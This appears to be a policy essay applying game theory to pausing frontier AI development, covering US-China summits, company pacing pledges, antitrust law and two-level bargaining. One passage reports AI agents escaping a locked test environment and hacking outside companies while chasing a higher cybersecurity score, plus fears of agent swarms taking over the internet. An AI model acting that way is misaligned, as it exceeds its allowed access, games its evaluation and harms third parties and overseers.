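When C is 1, racing pays better whatever the rival does, so both states race and each gets 0.28 when it could have had 0.50. Roussel and colleagues call this world Preemption. When C is 3, the game is a stag hunt, which they call Trust, and each state does best by pausing if its rival pauses and racing if its rival races. When C is 10, pausing pays better whatever the rival does, and they call this world Safe Harmony. With these settings, Preemption changes to Trust when C reaches about 1.6, and Trust to Safe Harmony at about 8.9.

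The remaining world, Subversion, appears when one state is well ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both states raced or both paused. The laggard has a 12 percent chance of winning if both pause, but 38 percent if it races alone. When C is 2, it accepts the risk and races. The leader prefers to pause even if the laggard races, because it still has a 62 percent chance of winning safely.

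The next table applies the formulas to three sizes of lead, again with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. The percentages are the leader's chance of winning when both states make the same choice.

| C | States level (50%) | Leader slightly ahead (73%) | Leader well ahead (88%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Both race or both pause | Both race | Only the laggard races |
| 3 | Both race or both pause | Both race or both pause | Only the laggard races |
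| 5 | Both race or both pause | Both pause | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause | Both pause |

When C is 2, a slight lead is worse than no lead, because the laggard has more to gain from racing than an evenly matched rival would, and the leader isn't far enough ahead to pause while the laggard races.

A smaller winner's advantage makes a pause easier to sustain. If W falls to 0.7, level states leave Preemption at C = 0.8 and reach Safe Harmony at C = 5.9. Greater uncertainty also helps: with W back at 1 and σ at 0.2, the two thresholds are 0.8 and 2.2, because racing alone raises a state's chance of winning only to 68 percent.

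The results also depend on the assumed risk. Roussel and colleagues note that median forecasts of the chance of human extinction are often around 5 percent. If racing carried a 5 percent risk of catastrophe, level states would leave Preemption only when C reached 2.9, though they would reach Safe Harmony at 5.2. The model uses one number for both the risk of racing and the head start it brings, so lowering the risk also shrinks the head start.

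The model assumes that one state always builds superintelligence, even if both pause, so the world never loses the benefits by pausing. It therefore considerably understates the losses from a moratorium lasting decades.

The outcome also depends on how bad the governments think a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues argue that this perceived harm is rising, and cite open letters from experts, opinion polls, the Biden administration's executive order on AI safety and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023. Most of this evidence predates the second Trump administration, which, according to Werbach, treats AI as a race that America can and should win.

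A more important limitation for reciprocity is that each state in the model moves only once, so neither can punish the other later. When a pause is stable, that is because both states fear a catastrophe. The model therefore shows when two governments would want to keep a pause, but not whether they could hold each other to one they were tempted to break.

### Testing the two-player assumption

Roussel and colleagues base their two-player assumption on the "immense concentration of computational infrastructure and talent", but give no figures for it. They leave larger games to future work, though they expect more players would make a pause harder to sustain.

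Extending their formula to several evenly matched states suggests that they are right. With W at 1 and σ at 0.1, a state would pause alongside one other pausing state if C were at least 1.6. That threshold rises to 2.5 with two other pausing states and to 3.7 with eleven. The C needed for a state to pause while all the others race rises from 8.9 to 12.2 and then 17.1. With more states, each has a smaller chance of winning if everyone pauses, so it gives up less by racing.

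A state far behind the others has much less effect. Suppose two equally matched leaders pause and a third state has only a 2 percent chance of winning if it pauses too. Racing alone could raise that chance to 10 percent and would create a 1.5 percent risk of catastrophe. If C is 3, each leader would still do better to keep pausing than to join the race.

Concentration therefore justifies a two-state model, as long as other countries stay well behind. Roussel and colleagues accept that more states may build the necessary capacity, and Werbach considers it quite uncertain whether two countries will keep dominating advanced AI.

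Treating each country as one player is a further simplification, as Roussel and colleagues acknowledge. They point out that a US president also plays a domestic game, with an election every four years, which may reward choices that are bad for the country in the long run.

### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first government dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments announced this as a shared affirmation in separate accounts of the meeting, though Werbach describes it as a signed agreement. The affirmation covers one use of AI and doesn't limit how capable AI may become.

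Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. In Beijing in May, they agreed to build a stable relationship "on the basis of fairness and reciprocity," according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). "Reciprocity" here is a loose diplomatic term meaning that each country should treat the other as it is treated, above all in trade.

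AI and trade were closely linked in the talks that followed. Days before Xi visited Washington in September, the two countries' negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the Chinese state news agency's account of the Washington summit, includes one item on AI. The governments agreed to set up an "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), has nearly the same wording but calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue." The White House said the leaders had agreed to use that term, according to CBS News'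 *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Xinhua used "AI." The two militaries also promised to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication but had not yet done so.

On November 10, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he wanted the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). In September, according to the same article, Trump had been reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The arrangement included no commitment to slow AI development (ChinaTechNews.com, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). A week after the speech, the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what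 would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump told NBC that they thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI, but "we didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). He also said that day that he would not allow strong regulations meant to control or suppress AI.

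Bessent described a more specific agreement the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. He said competition between the two countries would not affect this agreement.

The Chinese accounts mention neither the guardrails nor the military agreement. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. Yang and Wang's fuller Chinese-language account for the same agency, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump", 2026), adds that Trump wanted more cooperation on superintelligence. Both accounts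 mention an agreed action plan, but it is for the relationship as a whole.

China may still have accepted what the American officials described, since human control of AI could include human control of military decisions. But if only one government has announced a commitment, that government will have trouble accusing the other of breaking it. Neither Chinese account mentions the new AI dialogue, and it is unclear whether the exchange planned for November took place.

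### How much of this is reciprocity?

In a repeated game, players can reciprocate only if they can observe each other's actions and base their responses on them. Compliance with most AI commitments would be hard to observe.

| Commitment | What the other government could observe |
|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear use (Lima, 2024) | Very little in peacetime |
| AI dialogue (Washington, 2026) | Whether officials attend and what they share |
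| Incident channel (Washington, 2026) | Warnings it receives, but not incidents that the other side hides |
| Minimum guardrails (Shenzhen, 2026) | Nothing until the two governments define them |
| Human involvement in major military actions (Shenzhen, 2026) | Very little, since it depends on the other side's internal procedures |

None of these accounts describes what either government would do if the other broke a commitment. The United States restricted China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, but when Bessent discussed the restrictions afterward, he did not link them to a breach of any AI agreement.

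The same two governments do practice reciprocity in trade, where each can see the other's tariffs, count its shipments and respond in kind. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) recounts that China restricted exports of rare earths in 2025 in response to US tariffs. The two sides later agreed a truce, which they extended in September 2026. They also worked on a plan for each to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of the other's goods, but had not settled the cuts by the end of the Shenzhen meeting. China's restrictions also reduced supplies to other countries, so a dispute between the two players can hurt third countries.

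The US-China record on AI up to November 2026 consists almost entirely of communication. The two leaders do keep meeting, which is one feature of a repeated game. Bessent called the meetings "historic in their frequency" in a speech covered by Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), and the two presidents planned a fourth for Miami in December. Frequent meetings give each leader an early chance to respond to the other's actions. But they make cooperation on AI easier to sustain only if each country is doing something for the other that it could stop doing.

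The incident channel comes closest to offering that. Suppose a Chinese laboratory loses control of a model during testing and Beijing warns Washington, though it could have kept quiet. Washington learns something useful, but Beijing is worse off for admitting a failure. If Washington later does the same, each has rewarded the other's candor. If Washington never sends a warning, Beijing can stop too, though it may be hard to tell whether Washington is hiding incidents or has had none.

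### The reply that communication comes first

Defenders of the summits can answer that governments must talk before they can reciprocate, because neither can punish a breach until both know what counts as one. If American and Chinese officials share their methods for testing models, they may agree on which results are dangerous, and a later agreement could use those results as its limits.

Communication can also keep an accident from ending cooperation. Two tit-for-tat players may retaliate endlessly after one mistaken defection. A government may avoid this if it can quickly explain an unauthorized training run. Bessent said one purpose of the dialogue was to prevent misunderstanding. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that crisis-management mechanisms and regular contact between officials could make the new stability outlast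 the friendship between two leaders.

Cold War history offers some support. The United States and the Soviet Union opened their hotline in 1963 and signed their first agreements limiting strategic arms nine years later, in 1972. But AI could change far more in nine years than nuclear weapons did in that period.

How much talks can achieve depends on which of Roussel and colleagues' scenarios the governments are in. In Trust, both prefer a joint pause and would fail to pause only because each fears the other will race, so reassurance could be enough. In Preemption, at least one would race even if it were sure the other would pause, and the other would then race too. Better communication would not remove that incentive to race, though it might persuade a government that a catastrophe would be worse than it had thought.

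Promises are unreliable even in Trust. In the earlier example with C at 3, a state that intends to race gets 0.33 if its rival pauses and −0.03 if its rival races. A state therefore wants its rival to pause even if it plans to race itself, and will promise to pause whether or not it means to. A government that warned its rival about an embarrassing failure would be easier to believe, because a government that was secretly racing would have more reason to hide the failure.

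## The case for starting with the companies

Even if presidents agree that AI should slow down, companies decide from day to day how fast it advances, so some people think the race among companies should be slowed first. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), the leading AI startups could in theory slow their models' progress at any time, though competition among them has driven some of the technology's biggest advances.

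Companies can also follow one another's progress more closely than governments can, because they can test a competitor's model as soon as it comes out. They release new models every few months, while a treaty may take years to negotiate. Shorter rounds raise the discount factor, which makes cooperation easier to sustain.

### Two firms that share a danger

Fudenberg and Koh ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them. Each firm's capability grows at a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). The safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research and the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g, also between 0 and 1.

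The disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible once the leading firm passes the threshold. Even after a pause begins, models that are already too capable stay dangerous until safety catches up with their capabilities.

A firm's profit rises at rate α with its own progress and falls at a smaller rate β with its rival's, so both firms earn more if they advance together.

In the simplest case, the chance of disaster per unit of time is a constant, h, whenever the leading firm is above the threshold. Suppose the firms start level, exactly on the threshold. If both race, their profits grow at the rate α − β. If both advance at speed g, they stay on the threshold and their profits grow at only g(α − β). Racing adds (1 − g)(α − β) to the growth of profits and h to the risk of losing them all, so both firms prefer pacing when

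h ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

If h is smaller than this, pacing cannot last. A firm that races earns at least as much as it would if both raced, because a slower rival only raises its profit, so it has no reason to accept less by pacing.

A race may continue even when both firms would prefer to pace. Suppose one firm has a slight lead and its rival will race whatever happens. The leader could stay on the threshold until the rival catches up. That would spare it the risk h for a while, but would cost it (1 − g)α in profit growth, because the rival's progress hurts it whether it slows down or not. The leader therefore keeps racing if

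h ≤ (1 − g)α.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, only racing is an equilibrium. Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing are. Above 1, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. If the danger grows as the leader gets further above the threshold, the same limits apply to an "effective hazard", the constant h that would make a race worth as much to the firms as it is under the growing danger.

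Between the limits, each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, where the effective hazard is 0.9, two level firms each get 0.40 times their starting profit by pacing and 0.345 times by racing. But a firm with a slight lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets only 0.340 times. A public promise might help here if it convinces each firm that the other will slow down too. Below the lower limit, both firms would want to race even if the promise to pace were believable.

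Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms give up less speed by waiting for it. If g rises to 0.9, the limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2. When safety is far behind, a leader prefers to keep racing, because pausing would mean a long and dangerous wait while its rival caught up. Firms that want to pace the frontier therefore do better to start early.

### How hidden progress makes restraint harder

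In the version of the model with a lag, a new capability earns money and creates danger only once it is public. A firm that races undetected before then gains a lead its rival can never close, because neither firm can go faster than full speed.

The table applies their formula to the numbers above, with firms discounting future profits at a rate of 3 per unit of time. In one unit of time, a racing firm can multiply its profit by about seven if its rival stands still.

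| Danger (h) | Equilibrium without a lag | Longest lag at which pacing can hold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Racing only | None |
| 0.6 | Racing or pacing | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | Racing or pacing | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | Racing or pacing | 0.61 |
| 1.1 | Pacing only | Any |

When the danger is only moderate, even a short lag makes cheating worthwhile. With a lag, a race between evenly matched firms also remains an equilibrium however great the danger, because a firm that slowed down alone would not reduce the risk its rival creates.

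Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. They suggest using embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with much the same access as its employees. If evaluators report on a model before its release, a rival can respond sooner, so a firm gains less by cheating.

### What a third firm would change

All of these results are for two firms, and Fudenberg and Koh prove nothing about three or more. Extending their simplest case to a third firm suggests that the outcome depends heavily on how that firm behaves.

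Suppose a third firm is level with the other two and follows the same strategy, and each rival's progress lowers a firm's profit at the rate β. If all three race, each firm's profit grows at α − 2β, which is 0 in the example. They gain nothing by racing together, so they prefer joint pacing however small the danger is. If the two rivals together lower a firm's profit only as much as one rival did before, the limits do not change. The third firm doesn't make pacing harder in either case, as long as everyone sees its progress and it holds back when the others do.

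A third firm that races regardless has the opposite effect. The danger depends only on the most capable firm, so once the racer reaches the frontier, the others cannot reduce the risk by slowing down, and they lose profit if they try. They have some time if the racer starts behind. Suppose it needs six months at full speed to reach the threshold's present level, and safety advances at half of full speed. Two leaders that stay on the threshold can then pace for a year before it catches up. But if the danger is moderate and firms see each other's actions only after a lag, the leaders might not cooperate even for that year. Each would want to start racing in secret shortly before the end, and expecting this, each would want to start earlier still, as in a game with a known last round.

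In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either departs from it. With more than two firms, that threat would become a collective punishment. The model also assumes that firms never defect by accident or misread what a rival has released.

### The offers of 2026

In February, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and critics held this against it before its stock market listing, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

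On June 4 Anthropic made a conditional offer instead. Jack Clark, a co-founder, and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research institute, warned that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors, might come soon, according to Quartz (2026). They wrote that Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. They wanted well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check on the others. They argued that a company that paused alone would only change who was in the lead.

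The offer is more cautious than tit-for-tat, because Anthropic would wait for verified restraint from others before showing any itself. If every company took that position, none would start showing restraint.

OpenAI had taken a different view in a report published the day before, writing that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must determine the rules (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

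On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its model training, and he later said the industry might have to pace development. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a hidden capability creates no danger until it is released, but these agents did damage during an internal test.

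The same month, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and the list had grown to 1,386 by September. The original signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked the US government to help build the tools for pacing, but did not commit any company to slowing down. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like labs to start designing such tools before the government got involved. One signatory, quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, had in mind a temporary slowdown that would still leave AI progress much faster than it is now.

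Amodei set out a plan on September 12. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives two reasons for it: AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and the July incident. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet. He thought that even an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

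- Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators ongoing access, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this step at once, whatever others did.
- Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

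Altman, Musk and Hassabis all said they agreed that day, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Altman called the evaluator step a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. Two days earlier, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had spoken against slowing down (Parekh, *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, 2026). Trump rejected the calls for regulation and called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy."

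Parekh summarized the reaction from the two capitals as "Washington and Beijing pass," and no Chinese developer is known to have joined the American executives. Amodei's plan did not include them. It limits coordination between companies to democratic countries and leaves dealings with China to governments, although Anthropic's June essay had called for labs in several countries to stop together. Alibaba, DeepSeek and the other Chinese developers are therefore like the third firm that may race regardless. American companies could start without them, but how long they could continue depends on the size of the American lead.

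### What the companies had done by December

Companies adopted embedded evaluators faster than any other part of the plan. In October, Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays in publication.

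Evaluators shorten the lag only if rivals learn what they find. If OpenAI treats the capabilities of an unreleased model as confidential, METR may know that the company is racing without Anthropic knowing. METR works inside both companies, but it does not automatically tell one what it learns at the other.

David Karpf's *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) raises a different problem. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that the government can impose serious penalties to support those supervisors. METR cannot fine anyone, though this would not matter in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the rival's racing is the penalty and evaluators need only supply the information. With several companies, someone would also need the power to penalize the defector alone, and evaluators without that power would be much weaker than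 bank supervisors.

In September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Fortune reported that in the same month OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its agents escaped again. Both decisions involved a sacrifice, but OpenAI made them in response to its own failures, not, as far as is evident, to a rival's restraint. Shelving a finished model also keeps it from customers without necessarily slowing the company's own progress. If the company keeps using the model internally, the gap between its public and hidden capabilities widens.

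The most direct attempt at pacing came on November 30. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed principles for a law and described steps that Anthropic was taking voluntarily. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

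Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Even on his optimistic assumption that there will be six more generations of models between the start of AI self-improvement and the level he fears, the waits would add up to only twelve weeks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects more broadly that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence while it tries to set a good example.

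The delay is small, but unlike the June offer, it does not depend on what anyone else does. A player who doubts the others can sensibly begin with a small sacrifice and increase it if they respond. For this to become reciprocity, rivals would need to confirm that Anthropic was waiting, match the delay, and see Anthropic lengthen its own in return.

### Why a credible pause can look like a cartel

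Economists use repeated games to explain how companies keep prices high, and the same methods would help companies keep AI development slow. That similarity is a problem under American antitrust law, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. A few kinds are illegal "per se", whatever their justification, and agreements to limit output are a standard example.

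*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that a court could treat a joint pause by rival companies as a limit on output, because they would be agreeing to hold back what they sell. To make the pause credible, the companies would commit to it, notify one another of dangerous results, verify compliance and set consequences for cheating. Each of these features helps a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are.

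Felstead illustrates this with a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which companies test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and other developers stop work on similar models. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds. The legal risk depends on what obliges the companies to stop.

| What makes companies pause | Antitrust risk | What rivals can rely on |
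|---|---|---|
| Each company's own decision, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement | Little, since any company can resume when it likes |
| Separate contracts with the same auditor | Intermediate, because one company's failed test still limits another's output | The auditor's tests and the contracts |
| A formal agreement among the companies | High, because a court may condemn it outright | Explicit commitments to one another |
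| A law that requires a pause | Low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy | The government's enforcement |

Even under the rule of reason, safety might not count as a defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks courts might be more sympathetic when the risk is catastrophic and falls on people outside the market. Still, a company's lawyers would have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the plaintiffs' losses.

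The September statements led to a lawsuit within a week. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations between companies. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption, and its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On September 18, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, arguing that an agreement to slow down would make their subscriptions less valuable.

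*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes how the plaintiffs built their complaint almost entirely from public statements. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance. They cite his remark about a waiver as proof that the companies understood the legal risk, and OpenAI's decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

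In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms sign no agreement, and each paces because it expects the other to. A pause that each company chose independently would carry little legal risk. But when racing and pacing are both equilibria, companies need some reason to expect restraint from one another. The obvious way to create that expectation is to talk about it, and the plaintiffs in the lawsuit are using such talk as evidence of a conspiracy.

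Reformers have proposed several ways to address the antitrust problem. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could issue guidance saying that they will judge sincere safety cooperation under the rule of reason. In February 2026, the two agencies opened an inquiry into collaborations among competitors. A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a particular plan. Congress could create a safe harbor, perhaps modeled on the existing exemption for sharing information about cybersecurity threats, as Lawfare suggested. Or it could require companies to stop at specified danger levels. Felstead considers a legal requirement the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

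Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, and the most common view was that agency guidance would be useful. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubted, because of the engineers' case, that agencies are allowed to weigh safety benefits against lost competition.

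Guidance also offers limited protection. State attorneys general do not have to follow federal enforcement policy, and private plaintiffs could still sue, as the four subscribers did. An American waiver would not cover Europe. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, notes that companies there have nobody to ask for a waiver. A legal exemption may be enough for companies to share test results, but a binding agreement to slow down probably needs a government to order or supervise it.

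### Does pacing protect the leaders?

Many critics suspect that a slowdown would mainly benefit the companies already in front. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to go public. He concludes that the industry cannot police itself. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse." These critics object to companies setting the pace, and setting it by law would answer much of their objection.

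In August, the technology investor David Sacks argued against mandatory government testing, saying that it would create long queues and handicap the United States against China, and that AI is "too powerful to centralize." Fortune (2026) published a reply comparing AI companies to San Francisco's restaurants, which are heavily regulated but still number more than 3,000. The comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but opening a restaurant doesn't require billions of dollars' worth of computing power. The fixed cost of a safety test matters less to OpenAI than to a small company trying to catch up with it.

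Whether pacing protects the leaders depends largely on what the limit applies to. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader loses its lead because it slows down at the safety threshold while the follower races until the two are level. A cap on how capable any model may be, given the current state of safety research, would have the same effect, whereas a cap on how fast each company may improve would keep the companies in their present order.

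Amodei's proposals contain elements of both. His September essay says coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage," which is what his critics fear. But the 14-day wait applies only to models that advance the frontier, so a law imposing it on every company would delay the leader and not companies still catching up.

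## The case for bargaining at home and abroad together

The argument for bargaining at home and abroad together is that neither bargain can last without the other. A government will struggle to restrain its companies while foreign rivals race, and it cannot offer a foreign government restraint that its own companies won't deliver. For example, a law that slowed every American company would need votes in Congress, where many members would first ask what Chinese companies had to give up. Officials in Beijing would ask the same about American companies.

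*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) calls this kind of negotiation a two-level game, because a government needs one deal that both a foreign government and its own domestic actors will accept.

### Two tables

Putnam pictures each national leader sitting at two tables. Foreign leaders sit at the international table, and legislators, government agencies, interest groups and the leader's own advisers sit at the domestic one. If they are unhappy, the foreign leaders can end the talks and the domestic actors can remove the leader from office. A leader may describe a deal differently at each table, but the policy itself has to be the same at both.

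His main example is a 1978 summit in Bonn. The United States wanted West Germany and Japan to stimulate their economies, while the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, complained about how much oil America imported. Schmidt agreed to a stimulus worth 1 percent of national output, Japan promised to aim for 7 percent growth, and President Jimmy Carter promised to lift controls on domestic oil prices by the end of 1980. The governments kept almost all of these promises.

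Putnam argues that the deal was possible only because a powerful minority in each government already wanted what other governments were demanding. Schmidt posed as reluctant, but he privately favored a stimulus and "let himself be pushed" into it. Without foreign pressure, these minorities would probably have lost the argument at home.

A summit can also change votes by offering something that domestic politics cannot. Suppose most legislators oppose lifting oil price controls, but some would accept it in return for more jobs in export industries. A summit deal that speeds up growth abroad can create those jobs, but no domestic bargain can. Putnam calls this "synergistic linkage." American and Chinese officials already discuss AI alongside trade, so a senator with little interest in AI might vote to limit it if the same deal brought Chinese orders for her state's farmers.

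The Bonn deal had no safeguards against cheating. West Germany and Japan enacted their parts more than six months before Carter acted on oil prices, so by the logic of the prisoner's dilemma he should have broken his promise. Yet hardly anyone in his administration, on either side of the oil debate, dismissed the promise as irrelevant. But these governments were allies, and some of Carter's own officials wanted to lift the oil price controls anyway.

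### A cap on training compute

Putnam divides a negotiation into two levels. At Level I, the negotiators reach a tentative agreement. At Level II, each side's domestic actors decide whether to ratify it. They can only accept or reject it, because any amendment would reopen the talks. A country's win-set is the set of deals its domestic actors would accept, so an agreement is possible only if the two countries' win-sets overlap.

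Suppose two countries, A and B, are negotiating a cap on yearly growth in the computing power that companies use for their largest training runs. On a scale from 0 to 10, a cap of 0 allows no growth and a cap of 10 allows as much as companies want. A has more chips and prefers a loose cap. B prefers a tight one, so that A's lead does not grow. A's domestic actors would accept any cap of at least 4, and B's would accept any cap up to 7, so the win-sets overlap between 4 and 7. If the negotiators choose the midpoint, they agree on 5.5.

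| Situation | A accepts | B accepts | Overlap | Agreed cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before lobbying | 4 to 10 | 0 to 7 | 4 to 7 | 5.5 |
| A's companies lobby | 6 to 10 | 0 to 7 | 6 to 7 | 6.5 |
| A's companies lobby harder | 8 to 10 | 0 to 7 | None | None |
| A's government then compensates one company | 6.5 to 10 | 0 to 7 | 6.5 to 7 | 6.75 |
| Each government also binds its own companies | 5 to 10 | 0 to 8 | 5 to 8 | 6.5 |

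Moderate lobbying gets A a looser cap, but harder lobbying prevents any deal. Companies have good reason to lobby, because the cost of a cap falls mainly on a few of them while its benefits are spread over everyone. Putnam expects groups with such concentrated interests to have special influence over ratification. Precise rules can make the problem worse by showing each company what it stands to lose. Goldstein and Martin (2000) argue in *Legalization, Trade Liberalization, and Domestic Politics* that more binding trade rules changed how interest groups mobilized, so making an agreement more binding does not always produce more cooperation.

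In the third row, suppose that A has five leading companies and that a cap can pass only if at least three of them tolerate it. The lowest caps they would tolerate are 3, 5, 8, 9 and 9.5, so A's lower limit is 8. If the government offers the third company cheap electricity, and the company will then tolerate a cap of 6.5, A's limit also falls to 6.5. The same offer to the first company would not change the limit, because that company already supports the deal. Putnam therefore judges a side payment by how much it improves the chances of ratification, not by its total value to the receiving country.

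A promise that binds the other side's companies can do more. A's companies fear, in part, that B's companies will ignore the cap. If B's government agrees to license and inspect its companies, each of A's companies might tolerate a cap 1.5 points lower, which brings A's limit down to 5. If A's government makes the same promise, B might accept a cap of 8 because it can expect A's companies to comply. B refused anything above 7 when it expected them to cheat.

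### When weakness at home is strength abroad

In the second row of the table, A gained from having less freedom to compromise. The economist Thomas Schelling described this advantage almost thirty years before Putnam, writing that a negotiator's power often rests on "a manifest inability to make concessions." This idea became known as Schelling's conjecture. When the United States negotiated the Panama Canal treaty, its secretary of state repeatedly reminded the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to accept it.

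The tactic is riskier when a negotiator does not know how far the other side can go. Suppose the highest cap B would accept is equally likely to be anywhere from 5 to 9. A's government would accept any cap above 4, and it values a cap by how far it exceeds 4. The negotiators again agree on the midpoint between the two limits, and failure is worth 0 to A.

| Lowest cap A's domestic actors accept | Chance of a deal | Average cap if there is a deal | A's expected gain |
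|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 5.5 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 100% | 6.0 | 2.00 |
| 6 | 75% | 6.75 | 2.06 |
| 7 | 50% | 7.5 | 1.75 |
| 8 | 25% | 8.25 | 1.06 |

A does best with a limit of about 5.7. At 8, it does worse than it would without any extra constraint. The conjecture therefore holds only for mild constraints. It also holds less well when failure is dangerous. If A would lose 3 points in an unrestrained race, its best limit drops to 5, and a limit of 6 is already worse than 4.

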